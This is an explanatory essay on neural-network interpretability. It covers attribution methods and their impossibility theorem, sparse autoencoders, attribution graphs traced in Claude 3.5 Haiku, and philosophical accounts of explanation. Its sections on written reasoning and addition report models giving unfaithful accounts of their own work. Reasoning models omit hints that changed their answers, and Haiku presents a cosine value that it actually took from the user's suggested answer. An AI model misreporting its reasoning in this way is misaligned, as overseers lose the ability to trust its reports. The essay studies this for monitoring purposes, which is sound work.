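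Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 25 researchers and engineers and asked which they would rely on. Some preferred a method because of its theory or because it was newer, and others chose the explanation that matched their intuition. Matching intuition is a poor criterion for anyone looking for accidental cues, because an explanation that correctly gave the station branch a high score would look wrong, and the user might discard it.

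In the study's best-known result, 86 per cent of responses described either an arbitrary rule of thumb or no method for resolving such conflicts at work. The figure comes from only 14 people. Seven had personal rules, five had no method, and two suggested measuring how well each explanation matched the model.

One response to the problem is to train networks so that the methods agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement to the training objective and lets the engineer choose how much agreement to require. This would spare practitioners some confusion, but two methods can agree and both give misleading answers to the applicant's question.

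### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves a limit on attribution methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output. It is linear if, when the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the score that its own function alone would give it.

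The difficulty appears even in a network with one input. Suppose the input is an applicant's credit rating, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1, and the output is her score for getting a loan. In network A, the output equals the rating. In network B, it rises to 1.5 at a rating of 0.5, then falls to 1 at a rating of 1. Both outputs go from 0 at the baseline to 1 for this applicant, so completeness requires an attribution of 1 in both cases. Yet a slightly better rating would raise her score in network A and lower it in network B.

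The theorem generalises this. For any two ways in which the output might respond to changes near the applicant, there are networks of both kinds in which the input has the same score. No rule for interpreting the score can therefore be reliable for all such networks. In symbols,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where sensitivity is the worst-case chance of detecting a given behaviour when the network has it, and specificity is the worst-case chance of correctly ruling it out when the network does not. Tossing a coin achieves equality, with 0.5 for each.

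The proof needs two assumptions. First, the baseline must lie partly outside the range of changes that the user asks about, as a black image normally does, and the input must be able to vary continuously across that range. Second, the set of possible networks must include functions built from straight pieces, like network B. Networks of moderate size that use the max function satisfy the second assumption. Most attribution methods give the right answer for plain weighted sums, which do not satisfy it.

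The theorem covers every possible network, but training might rarely produce the ones on which attribution methods fail. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of them tables and three image collections. They changed one input at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range and recorded whether the output rose or fell, and how much it varied. Then they checked whether the attribution scores predicted these results. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but every method was close to guessing on images.

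The results for tabular data are more worrying, because an applicant might well ask whether a higher income would help. The image tests treated single pixels as inputs, but people usually want to know about something that covers many pixels, such as a source tag or a tumour.

Researchers do draw the kind of conclusion that the theorem shows to be unreliable. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a 2021 *Nature* study of cancer trials, which took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival results. The two-input network is a counterexample to that inference, since both inputs score 0 but removing either one changes the output.

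Despite the theorem, the gradient is reliable for small enough changes to the input. A user can also skip the scores and run the network many times on altered inputs. For ten inputs, such as the pixels under a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a harmful sensitivity more than 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms, provided the output cannot change faster than the inputs do. That takes little computation for a small network, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the method would be infeasible for a whole photograph.

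*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint with a machine-checked proof, argues that when cues occur together, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete, where complete means that it puts every pair in order. Suppose the bank's neuron is trained on records in which a missed payment and the station branch always coincide. Whichever cue started with the higher weight will still have the higher weight after training. Two neurons that started with the weights in opposite orders would predict equally well on those records, but a faithful ranking would have to differ between them, so it could not be stable. The bank could avoid this conflict by ranking the two cues as tied, which would also accurately summarise what its records show.

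### Tests with a known answer

Nobody knows the correct scores for a real network, so it is hard to tell a bad attribution method from a good one applied to a badly behaved network. Some researchers therefore build cases in which they know part of the answer. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) arranges several pictures in a grid and disconnects some of them from the output, so any credit given to a disconnected picture must be a mistake. Removal did well on this test. Quite different methods also performed similarly when applied at the same depth in the network, so some apparent differences between methods come from the layer at which they were applied.

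*AGOP-IxG* (2026) uses artificial tables with 20 inputs. In one, only five inputs affect the correct answer and the other 15 are noise. The weakness is that the answer key is based on the rule behind the data, and the network may have learned something else. A method that gives a noise input a high score could be correctly reflecting the network's error. For the more complicated tables, the key is also calculated by multiplying a gradient by an input, which may favour methods that work the same way.

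*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) defines the right answer by intervening on the inputs, which is sensible if the user wants to know what would happen if an input changed. But an answer key based on removing one input at a time would mark the zeros for the two-input network as wrong, although they correctly answer a different question. Someone therefore has to choose the question before a benchmark can be used to rank methods.

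Tests of robustness have a similar problem. They change an input slightly and penalise a method if its scores change a lot. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, point out that the usual tests largely ignore whether the network's output changed too. If it did, the scores ought to change, and the test is measuring a weakness of the network. They propose a stricter definition of similar inputs to separate the network's weaknesses from the method's.

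In *Playing the network backward* (2026), averaging the gradient over 50 noisy copies of the input beat the plain gradient on all eight measures, and by more than integrated gradients did. Anyone who publishes attribution scores should at least state the method and the baseline, since either can change the result. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) offers a reporting checklist for methods with additive scores.

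### Finding a faulty cue, and knowing what it is

Defenders of attribution can argue that the methods find real faults. A heatmap drew attention to the source tag in the horse photographs, and the researchers then confirmed the fault by altering the pictures. Used this way, a heatmap only has to suggest where to look, because a separate experiment tests whether the fault is real. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues doesn't count against this procedure, since the alternative they propose is also to change the input and watch the output. The two-object experiments in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* also support the defenders, because the researchers knew which object was the right one and the maps found it.

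This is a good case for using maps to search for faults, but it gives only weak support for using them to certify that a network has none, because a cue that a map doesn't show may remain unknown.

Sundararajan and colleagues define an attribution as a list with one number for each input. For a photograph, even a perfectly correct map therefore shows where the evidence lay but not what the network detected there. The heatmaps that highlighted the optic disc did not show which property of the disc mattered. To find out, somebody would have to alter one property at a time, for instance by darkening the disc without moving its edge. In the case of the horses, the map marked a corner of the picture, and a person had to recognise the source tag there.

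A list with one number per input also can't show that a and b cancel out in the two-input network. A score for the pair would show it. This score is the output with both present, minus the output with each alone, plus the output with neither, or 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2. But an image of 784 pixels has 306,936 pairs, and a network may combine far more than two pixels at a time.

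## Tracing the computation inside, and comparing it with what the network says

A reader can look inside the two-neuron network and see how its two inputs cancel out. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs, want to explain language models in the same way. They look for meaningful parts of the computation and trace how these parts affect one another. They can also ask a language model how it got its answer and compare the reply with the trace.

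### Building a dictionary of features

Cammarata's essay argues that single neurons are good enough units for this work. Most researchers of recent years expected superposition instead, and looked for features with a sparse autoencoder. This second network takes the list of activations x from one layer, turns it into a much longer list z in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild x from z. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) gives the standard form:

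z = max(0, W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

W_enc and W_dec are tables of weights, the two b's are biases, and x̂ is the rebuilt list. Each entry of z stands for one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. Together the columns form the dictionary. Gradient descent adjusts the weights and biases to reduce

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of z)

with every direction held at length 1. The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt activations. The second is a penalty on active features, and λ sets how heavy it is. Some versions drop the penalty and simply keep the k largest entries of z.

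Training penalises the sum of the dictionary's entries, which sometimes favours a false description of the activations. The five features that share two neurons, spaced around a circle, show how this happens. A cat and a car together give activations of 1.31 and 0.95. A dictionary with the five directions can rebuild these exactly as 1 × cat + 1 × car, or as about 2.6 × car + 1.6 × bridge. The entries add up to 2 in the first case and 4.2 in the second, so the penalty correctly favours the cat and the car. But a car on a bridge gives 0.62 and 0, which the dictionary can rebuild either as 1 × car + 1 × bridge or as 0.62 × cat. The entries add up to 2 and 0.62, so the penalty favours a cat that is not in the picture.

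The features in the dictionary come without labels, so researchers label them much as they label neurons, by hand or with a language model, using passages that activate them strongly. They may also check which words a feature makes more likely. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found that labels written by people were generally more reliable than automatic ones.

A label is a guess about what a feature does, so researchers test it by changing the feature while the model runs. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from the AI company Anthropic, where they work. They described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache and pain in the upper right abdomen, and asked the model which other symptom to ask about. It answered "visual disturbances". Features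 labelled as pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy, were active, although the word was not in the question. When the researchers suppressed those features, the most likely answer became decreased appetite, which would fit a gall bladder problem. This is good evidence that the features contributed to the original answer and that their label is roughly right.

### From features to an attribution graph

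A circuit is a set of features and the weighted connections between them that together carry out one task. To trace circuits, Ameisen and colleagues use a relative of the autoencoder called a transcoder. An autoencoder rebuilds a layer's activations from those same activations, but a transcoder predicts what a layer of neurons will put out from what goes in, so its features can stand in for the neurons. The largest one for Haiku had 30 million features. For each prompt, the researchers then build an attribution graph:

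1. They run the prompt through the original model and hold the attention strengths fixed at the values it computed.
2. They replace the neurons with features, and add an error term wherever the features' output differs from the neurons'.
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one, which is its activation multiplied by the weight between the two.
4. They remove whatever has little effect on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes (features, tokens and error terms) to a tenth and loses 20 per cent of the behaviour that the graph explains.
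5. They sort related features into groups by hand and label the groups.

With attention fixed, each feature's score before its threshold is a sum of contributions, like the applicant's score in the bank's formula. The graph therefore makes weights as simple to interpret as they were without hidden layers, but only for one prompt at a time. For the two-neuron network with both inputs present, it would show one hidden neuron contributing +2 and the other −2, whereas Shapley values give each input zero.

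Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to favour "Austin". A weaker direct connection also ran from Dallas to Austin. The graph describes the substitute network, so the researchers tested it on the original model. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

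### How a model added 36 and 59

Most people who add 36 and 59 on paper start with 6 + 9 = 15, write down the 5 and carry the 1. Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku uses two kinds of parallel path instead. One kind estimates the size of the answer. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. The other kind finds the last digit. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that pair, which activates one for sums ending in 5. Together, these results give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

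The feature for 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the network needs such entries. Suppose a single feature had to switch on exactly when two digits add up to 5. Its score is a weighted sum, so each digit adds its own contribution. The scores for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 are made of the same four contributions as the scores for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so both pairs of scores have the same total. If the first two scores are both above zero, at least one of the others must be too, and the feature would also switch on for a sum of 4 or 6. A single weighted sum cannot compute "exactly one of a and b" for much the same reason.

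To test the graph, the researchers reversed the sign of the "ends in 6" features. The model then answered 98, which keeps the tens digit but ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. The features for the size of the sum hardly changed. Reversing "ends in 9" gave 91, though by the same logic it should have been 92, and Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact digits. The finding that the two paths are separate is more reliable.

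The same table entry was also active in texts that contain no sum. One was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. Volume 36 came out 36 years after 1959, so the year ends in 5. Replacing the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998.

The researchers then asked Haiku how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced the answer again in this longer conversation and found the same features as before. The reply correctly describes the method taught in school, but it is not a faithful explanation, meaning one that matches the computation that produced the output.

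Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add separately, through whatever changes to its weights reduced the error. Nothing in that training required the explanation to match the method. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) compares the case to experiments in which people confidently give invented reasons for their own choices.

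### Reasoning written before the answer

Haiku described carrying only after it had answered, so the description can't have contributed to the answer. Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer. Each token of this text, called a chain of thought, becomes input for the tokens after it, so the text can be part of the computation. That is a reason to expect it to be more faithful than an explanation given afterwards, but the model can still leave out something that affected its answer.

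Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave two reasoning models multiple-choice questions with and without a clue to one of the answers, such as a remark that a professor favoured it. When a model switched to the suggested answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the clue. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Reasoning that omitted the clue was longer on average, so lack of space does not explain the omission. Further training that rewarded correct answers made Claude mention clues more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28 per cent on one set of questions and 20 per cent on a harder one.

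An attribution graph can sometimes show what happens in such a case. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23423 by 5, and told it that the user had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, as if it had calculated it. In the graph, the 0.8 came from dividing the user's 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the written reasoning consistently ended at the new one. They could not explain why the model used the user's answer, because the method takes the attention strengths as given.

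Other tests don't use a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions. If a model answers yes both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked the reverse, at least one of its arguments was probably written to fit the answer. Models trained to reason at length did better than others but were "still not entirely faithful". *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews experiments that cut the reasoning short, insert mistakes or reword it to test whether the answer depends on the reasoning. It also describes work that separates faithfulness from monitorability, which is how well a reader can tell from the text what is influencing a model. A chain of thought may seem faithful and still omit a key factor.

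The figures of 25 and 39 per cent show that when a model's written reasoning omits a factor, the omission is only weak evidence that the factor did not affect the answer. If a bank used a reasoning model and the model's text never mentioned the station branch, the branch could still have counted against the applicant. The figures do not estimate how much written reasoning is true, because the hint tests detect only one kind of omission and select cases in which the hint changed the answer. Written reasoning is also useful only if it stays readable, and OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra had become less readable.

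### Which internal states a model can report

A model might give better reports about a single concept than about a method. Lindsey tested this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He recorded the pattern of activations for a concept, added it to a model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. He counted a success only if the model said yes and named the concept. Claude Opus 4.1, which did best, succeeded about 20 per cent of the time under the most favourable settings. It almost never claimed to notice a thought when he had injected none, so lucky guesses are unlikely to explain its successes. But self-reports that miss most injected thoughts would be a poor way to find out what is happening inside a model.

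Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tried to find out which part of a model's activity it can put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, is a gradient averaged over many texts:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, and h_final is the list at the last layer, at the same token or a later one. The average covers 1,000 prompts. Multiplying h by J and converting the result into word scores ranks the words that these activations tend to make the model produce, now or later. Averaging matters because a gradient from a single text would mix this general tendency with whatever the model was about to write in that text.

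The lens can pick up intermediate steps that never appear in the output. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting, "nine" ranked high in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. In another test, they asked the model to think of a sport, and the lens showed "Soccer" just before the model named it. When they replaced the direction for soccer with the one for rugby, the model answered "Rugby". Over many such trials, the substitute was among the model's five most likely answers 88 per cent of the time.

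The researchers built the lens from effects on words, so some success at changing words is unsurprising. They therefore split the whole pattern of activations for a concept into a part made from 16 lens directions and a remainder, and compared the effects of swapping each. The lens part accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variation, yet swapping it put the substitute among the top five answers in 59 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainder, scaled to the same strength, did so in 5 per cent, and even this effect vanished when the researchers stopped the remainder from influencing the lens part in later layers.

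Gurnee and colleagues call the small reportable part a workspace, after a theory of consciousness in which the brain makes selected information available to many processes at once. They take no position on whether models have experiences. The workspace accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variation in activations at any layer. According to Anthropic, when researchers blocked the workspace, Claude still conversed normally but lost its more advanced abilities.

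Dehaene and colleagues describe the most useful experiment for judging self-reports, in which researchers gave a model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its workspace. The model then said the passage was in French, but still continued it in Spanish. Information about the language must have been available in at least two forms, one affecting the report and another affecting the writing. A model could therefore report accurately what is in its workspace and still be wrong about what is driving its behaviour.

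This could also explain the network's false account of carrying, if the two paths for addition lie outside the workspace. The neuroscientists suggest something similar but say there is not yet enough evidence.

A version of the injected-thought test shows how easily a model can produce a false report. The researchers wrote the start of the model's reply, a claim that it had detected a thought. With nothing injected, the most likely next word was "elephant". When they injected the lens direction for a concept earlier in the conversation, the model named that concept in most trials. That rate is much higher than 20 per cent, but the task was easier because the model no longer had to decide whether there was a thought to report.

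Neel Nanda repeated the main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. In his part of the commentary, he calls the evidence for some working memory of this kind compelling. But he expects the lens to miss important things, partly because it recognises only concepts that correspond to a single token, and to raise many false alarms. He adds that it finds the variables in a computation, such as the nine and the seven, but shows little of how the network calculates them.

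### How much the traces leave out

Attribution graphs are meant to show how a network calculates, but they often fail. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even there, they write, the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. When Haiku wrote rhyming couplets, the researchers found features for the planned rhyme in about half the poems. In the others, either the model had not planned the rhyme or the dictionary had no feature for the planned word, and the graphs don't show which.

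The substitute network is imperfect. Ameisen and colleagues tested their largest transcoder for a small 18-layer model, leaving out error terms, on tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence. The two networks had the same most likely token half the time. Error terms make the outputs match exactly for a given prompt, but nobody can interpret them, and a match does not prove that the two networks work in the same way. Graphs also remain large after pruning, often with hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, so the neat diagrams in the papers depend on a person's choice of which nodes to group together. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that lets outsiders make graphs of popular open models and check the grouping themselves.

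A more basic worry is that a dictionary can look meaningful even when the network behind it has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025, revised January 2026), Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied to autoencoders the kind of test that Adebayo and colleagues had applied to saliency maps. They replaced the weights of Pythia language models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) with random numbers and trained autoencoders on the activations. A language model wrote a description of each sampled feature, then read passages with some tokens marked and used the description to judge whether those tokens had really activated the feature.

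In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. As a control, the researchers fed the trained model fresh random noise for every token, and the scores were close to chance. The smallest models showed a clearer difference between trained and random weights.

Even a random network represents the word "Colorado" in much the same way whenever it appears, so an autoencoder can find a feature for "Colorado" and a language model can describe it correctly. That description would reveal nothing that training had produced. Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they measured how many different tokens activate each feature. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in random networks they responded to only one or a few.

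The paper's first title was *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*. The new title identifies the scores as the problem, which fits the evidence better, and Heap and colleagues say that autoencoders may still find real features in trained models. Their result does little to weaken the addition case, which rests on changes to the model's answers, because a random network has no sensible answers to change.

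Autoencoders have also done poorly against simpler tools. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared them on 113 datasets with ordinary probes, which are weighted sums fitted to activations to detect a known property. The autoencoders won on some datasets but gave no consistent advantage, even with scarce or mislabelled data, where the researchers had expected them to help. A probe is therefore probably the better choice for somebody who already suspects the station branch. An autoencoder might still help find cues that nobody suspects, since training a probe requires examples of what it is meant to detect.

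Two dictionaries for the same network can differ as well. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. The resulting dictionaries shared about 30 per cent of their features. A feature that appears in only one dictionary may still be useful, but it is hard to regard either dictionary as the list of what the network represents.

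Circuits have the same problem. Suppose a network contains two copies of the two hidden neurons, each with half the original weight to the output, and the answer is yes whenever the output exceeds 0.25. Either copy alone reproduces every answer, so a researcher looking for the smallest sufficient circuit could report either one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues searched small networks trained on logical rules and found many circuits that reproduced the behaviour perfectly, as well as several logical interpretations of a single circuit. Removing parts of the network would reveal the spare copy in the two-copy example, but a large model has far too many combinations of parts to test them all.

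### Fewer connections, and weights taken apart

Researchers at OpenAI have tried to make the network itself easier to trace. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small language models on computer code while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, and a researcher can follow them without using a second network as a substitute for the first.

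Quoted text in the programming language Python must end with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and one circuit supplies that closing mark. One of its neurons detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single from double. An attention step then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end, where the model produces the matching one. The model could still do the task after the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with average values, but it failed when they removed the few parts inside.

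For the tasks Gao and colleagues tested, the circuits in their sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar prediction error. One circuit judged how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal over the preceding text, so the researchers predicted that a long enough text would dilute the signal and cause a mistake, and it did. Correctly predicting an unseen failure is a harder test of an explanation than fitting the examples it was based on. However, sparse models need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of the same ability. They also don't directly explain the models already in use, though the researchers had some early success in linking a sparse model to an existing dense one.

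Another approach leaves the network as it is and takes its weights apart. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, look for components that add up to the original weights:

W = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ

The procedure splits the network's weights into components that must add up to the original weights. A single weight of 5, for example, might consist of 3 from a component that helps with French and 2 from one that helps with arithmetic. The procedure searches for components that are each as simple as possible, with as few as possible needed for any one input. Autoencoders describe the activations without explaining how the network produces them, whereas these components are parts of the weights that produce them.

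The method recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks, including one that stored features in superposition, but it required a lot of computation and was sensitive to its settings. Later in 2025 Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey published a more stable version, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, which builds W from much simpler pieces that each read one direction and write one direction. They tested it on somewhat larger toy networks whose mechanisms they again knew in advance. Nobody knows a language model's mechanisms in advance, so researchers would have to validate a decomposition as they did the two addition paths, by using it to predict what happens when somebody changes a part.

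## What can be explained when nobody designed the parts

Suppose a programmer at the bank writes a line of code that adds 2 to the score of anyone who has missed a payment. A colleague can ask the programmer what the line is for. The neuron that the bank trained on its records may also have a weight of 2, but nobody chose that weight, so the colleague has nobody to ask. This is a good reason to expect a trained network to be hard to explain, but it does not show that the network cannot be explained.

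### The design stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished several ways of predicting what a thing will do. Someone who takes the physical stance works from its materials and the laws of physics. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that it has a purpose and works as intended. People who set an alarm clock expect it to ring at seven, whether it contains springs or a chip. (Dennett's intentional stance treats a thing as an agent with beliefs and desires.)

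With a written program, a reader can take the design stance towards each part, because its author put it there for a reason. The argument against explaining trained networks then runs as follows:

1. To explain a part from the design stance, a person has to know what it is for.
2. A part of a program is for whatever its author meant it to do.
3. The parts of a trained network have no author.
4. Therefore nobody can explain them from the design stance.

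The conclusion depends on the assumption that only a designer can give a part its purpose, and Dennett disagreed. He took the design stance towards hearts and kidneys as well as clocks, because natural selection favoured these organs for what they do. Anatomists had to discover by experiment that the heart is a pump, but that does not make the explanation any worse.

Training also favours what works, so a hidden neuron may detect something because detecting it reduced the error. *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists* (2020) likens explaining a network by its task, architecture and training to explaining an organism by its evolution or development. Researchers have almost completely explained at least one mechanism that nobody designed, the trigonometric method that the small network uses to add on a 113-hour clock. A mechanism therefore does not need to be designed to be explainable,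 though explaining a large network may still be far too hard.

But not everything in a network has a function. If the bank's two weights start 0.4 apart and always change by the same amount, they end 0.4 apart, and that gap serves no purpose.

When nobody designed a part, there is also no designer's intention to judge it against, which is the usual standard for calling something a fault. *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Páez, 2019) borrows from psychology the distinction between mechanistic and functional explanations. An alarm clock beeps because a circuit has closed (mechanistic) and because its owner wanted to wake up (functional). Only the functional explanation includes what the clock is supposed to do. For a trained network, what training rewarded can differ from what people wanted. A neuron that recognises a hospital's marker on an X-ray does what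 training rewarded, but the hospital would call it a fault. Someone who predicted the network's behaviour from the hospital's purpose would wrongly expect it to work equally well elsewhere.

### Four explanations of one X-ray score

In a simplified example based on the pneumonia networks, technicians at one hospital place a metal token in the corner of every X-ray, and those at another do not. Pneumonia is common only at the hospital with the token. After training on X-rays from both, a network gives a patient at that hospital a 0.70 probability of pneumonia. There are at least four ways to explain this prediction.

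| Explanation by | Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Objective and data | Why would a network come to use the token? | The token went with pneumonia in the training X-rays, so using it reduced the error |
| Mechanism | Which parts produced the score? | Certain neurons respond to the token, and their connections raise the score |
| Algorithm | What procedure do those parts carry out? | Add a fixed amount for the token to the evidence from the lungs |
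| What would have changed the output | What would have made the score different? | Without the token, it would have been 0.05 |

The figure of 0.05 can be calculated without access to the network. In the real data, 34.2 per cent of the X-rays from one hospital showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2 per cent from the other. The odds of pneumonia were therefore 0.52 and 0.012, a ratio of about 43, or a difference of 3.76 in log-odds. If the network gives the token exactly that weight, painting it out divides the patient's odds by 43 and lowers her probability from 0.70 to 0.05.

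The objective and the data can thus explain a good deal. *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (2022), which uses artificial networks to study the brain, explains why neurons respond as they do by naming the objective. But this kind of explanation only establishes what would have been useful for the network to learn. Another network trained on the same X-rays might recognise the hospital by how the hospital compresses its images, and painting out the token would then not affect that recognition. *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists* concedes that the link from task, architecture and training to the finished network is "typically not rigorous".

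To explain the score by mechanism, an engineer has to look inside the network. She could find neurons that respond to the token, suppress them and see whether the score falls. She would also learn which parts to change to repair the network without retraining it.

The algorithm is harder to establish, because different parts can carry out the same procedure. One network might detect the token with a single neuron and another with fifty, yet both might add the same fixed amount to the score. A third network might infer the hospital from the token, the contrast and the compression together, and start from that hospital's rate of pneumonia. Removing the token would correct the networks that add a fixed amount for it, but would hardly affect the one that combines several signs.

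Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes transparency of the algorithm, of its realisation in code, and of a particular run on particular hardware and data. Duede and Davey say that Appel and Haken's program for the Four Color Theorem was transparent in both algorithm and code. An engineer can read a neural network's code too, but it contains little more than instructions to multiply and add. The procedure for recognising pneumonia is in the weights, and nobody wrote it down. Transparency of the run would matter if the hospital's software cropped the token out of one X-ray before the network received it, because neither the algorithm nor the code would explain that patient's unusually low score.

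Changing the input and watching the output is the easiest of the four to do, but Páez doubts that it gives much understanding. Someone who knows only that greenhouse gases warm the planet cannot say what a huge volcanic eruption would do to the temperature. He argues that people who adjust a network's inputs likewise learn very weakly supported generalisations, and that real "what if" reasoning requires knowing how the model works. This seems right about other patients but too strict about this one, because an engineer who paints out the token and runs the network again gets its actual output for the altered image. She still does not know what the network would do if a sleeve half covered the token.

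### Who needs which explanation

In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2019) uses questions that the vision scientist David Marr asked about the brain to match explanations to people's roles. The person who enters the X-rays needs to know *what* the system does, meaning which inputs lead to which outputs. Doctors who act on the score, inspectors and patients need to know *why* it does so, which in Zednik's sense depends on what its inputs and outputs correspond to in the world. Engineers who have to change the network also need to know *how* and *where* the computation happens.

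Answering a why-question can therefore mean "looking out" at the surroundings in which the network learned and works, rather than looking inside it. A doctor who learns that the score partly reflects which hospital took the picture can discount it without knowing how the network works internally. Zednik's example is a network that told friendly tanks from enemy ones by the weather in the photographs. He calls the story probably apocryphal, but the pneumonia networks are a documented case of the same fault.

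His scheme also shows why one kind of explanation often needs another. A patient who hears only that her score would have been 0.05 without the token might take the token for a sign of disease. Somebody has to add that the token is a piece of metal unrelated to her lungs.

### How far the recipe explains the result

Some researchers would give up, at least for now, on reading the weights and study how networks learn instead. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network has millions of weights. People understand the code and can use it to build other networks. Lillicrap and Kording would therefore explain a network by its objective, learning rule, architecture and data.

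Their case rests on how far a system can be compressed. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. A conservative count for Go, 800 moves with 100 choices each, gives 100^800, or 10^1600, games, and nobody has found a short set of rules for playing it well. Nobody had managed to compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers. Much of the information such systems use is also arbitrary. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns often hold them. No short theory implies these facts, so a system that uses them has to store them.

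This argument is strong against a short description of everything a network does, but much weaker against a short explanation of one behaviour. For example, "the token raises the score" is short and could be entirely true. Lillicrap and Kording themselves accept that people may one day understand a network trained on ImageNet.

Their alternative also assumes that people understand training well enough for it to do the explaining. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, published in June, question this. They separate prediction opacity, which is not knowing what real-world patterns a trained network uses, from learning opacity, which is not understanding how the weights develop during training. This may seem to contradict Duede and Davey, who call the training procedure transparent, but a person can know a procedure exactly and still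 be unable to foresee its results. Stein and Raidl give the example of a formula from population biology:

next x = 4 × x × (1 − x)

Starting from 0.51, ten steps lead to 0.530. Starting from 0.52, they lead to 0.996.

Stein and Raidl regard training as a complex system of this general kind, in which the weights settle into a self-organised structure. They argue that three of its properties make it hard to understand:

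- **Sensitivity to the start.** In one experiment that Stein and Raidl cite, changing only the spread of the random starting weights decided whether a network learned at all.
- **Feedback.** Each update to a weight depends on the other weights, and then alters the updates to them. This makes it hard to derive a formula for how the weights develop, so researchers have to run experiments and generalise from the results.
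- **Sensitivity to the data.** The order of the training examples can affect both the speed of learning and the final accuracy. In another experiment, an invisible change to a single training image reversed the network's answers on 16 of 30 test images.

Because these properties are essential to how networks learn, Stein and Raidl conclude that "some sources of opacity in ML may be irreducible". They suspect that attempts to reduce opacity may be hopeless unless engineers build interpretable systems from the start.

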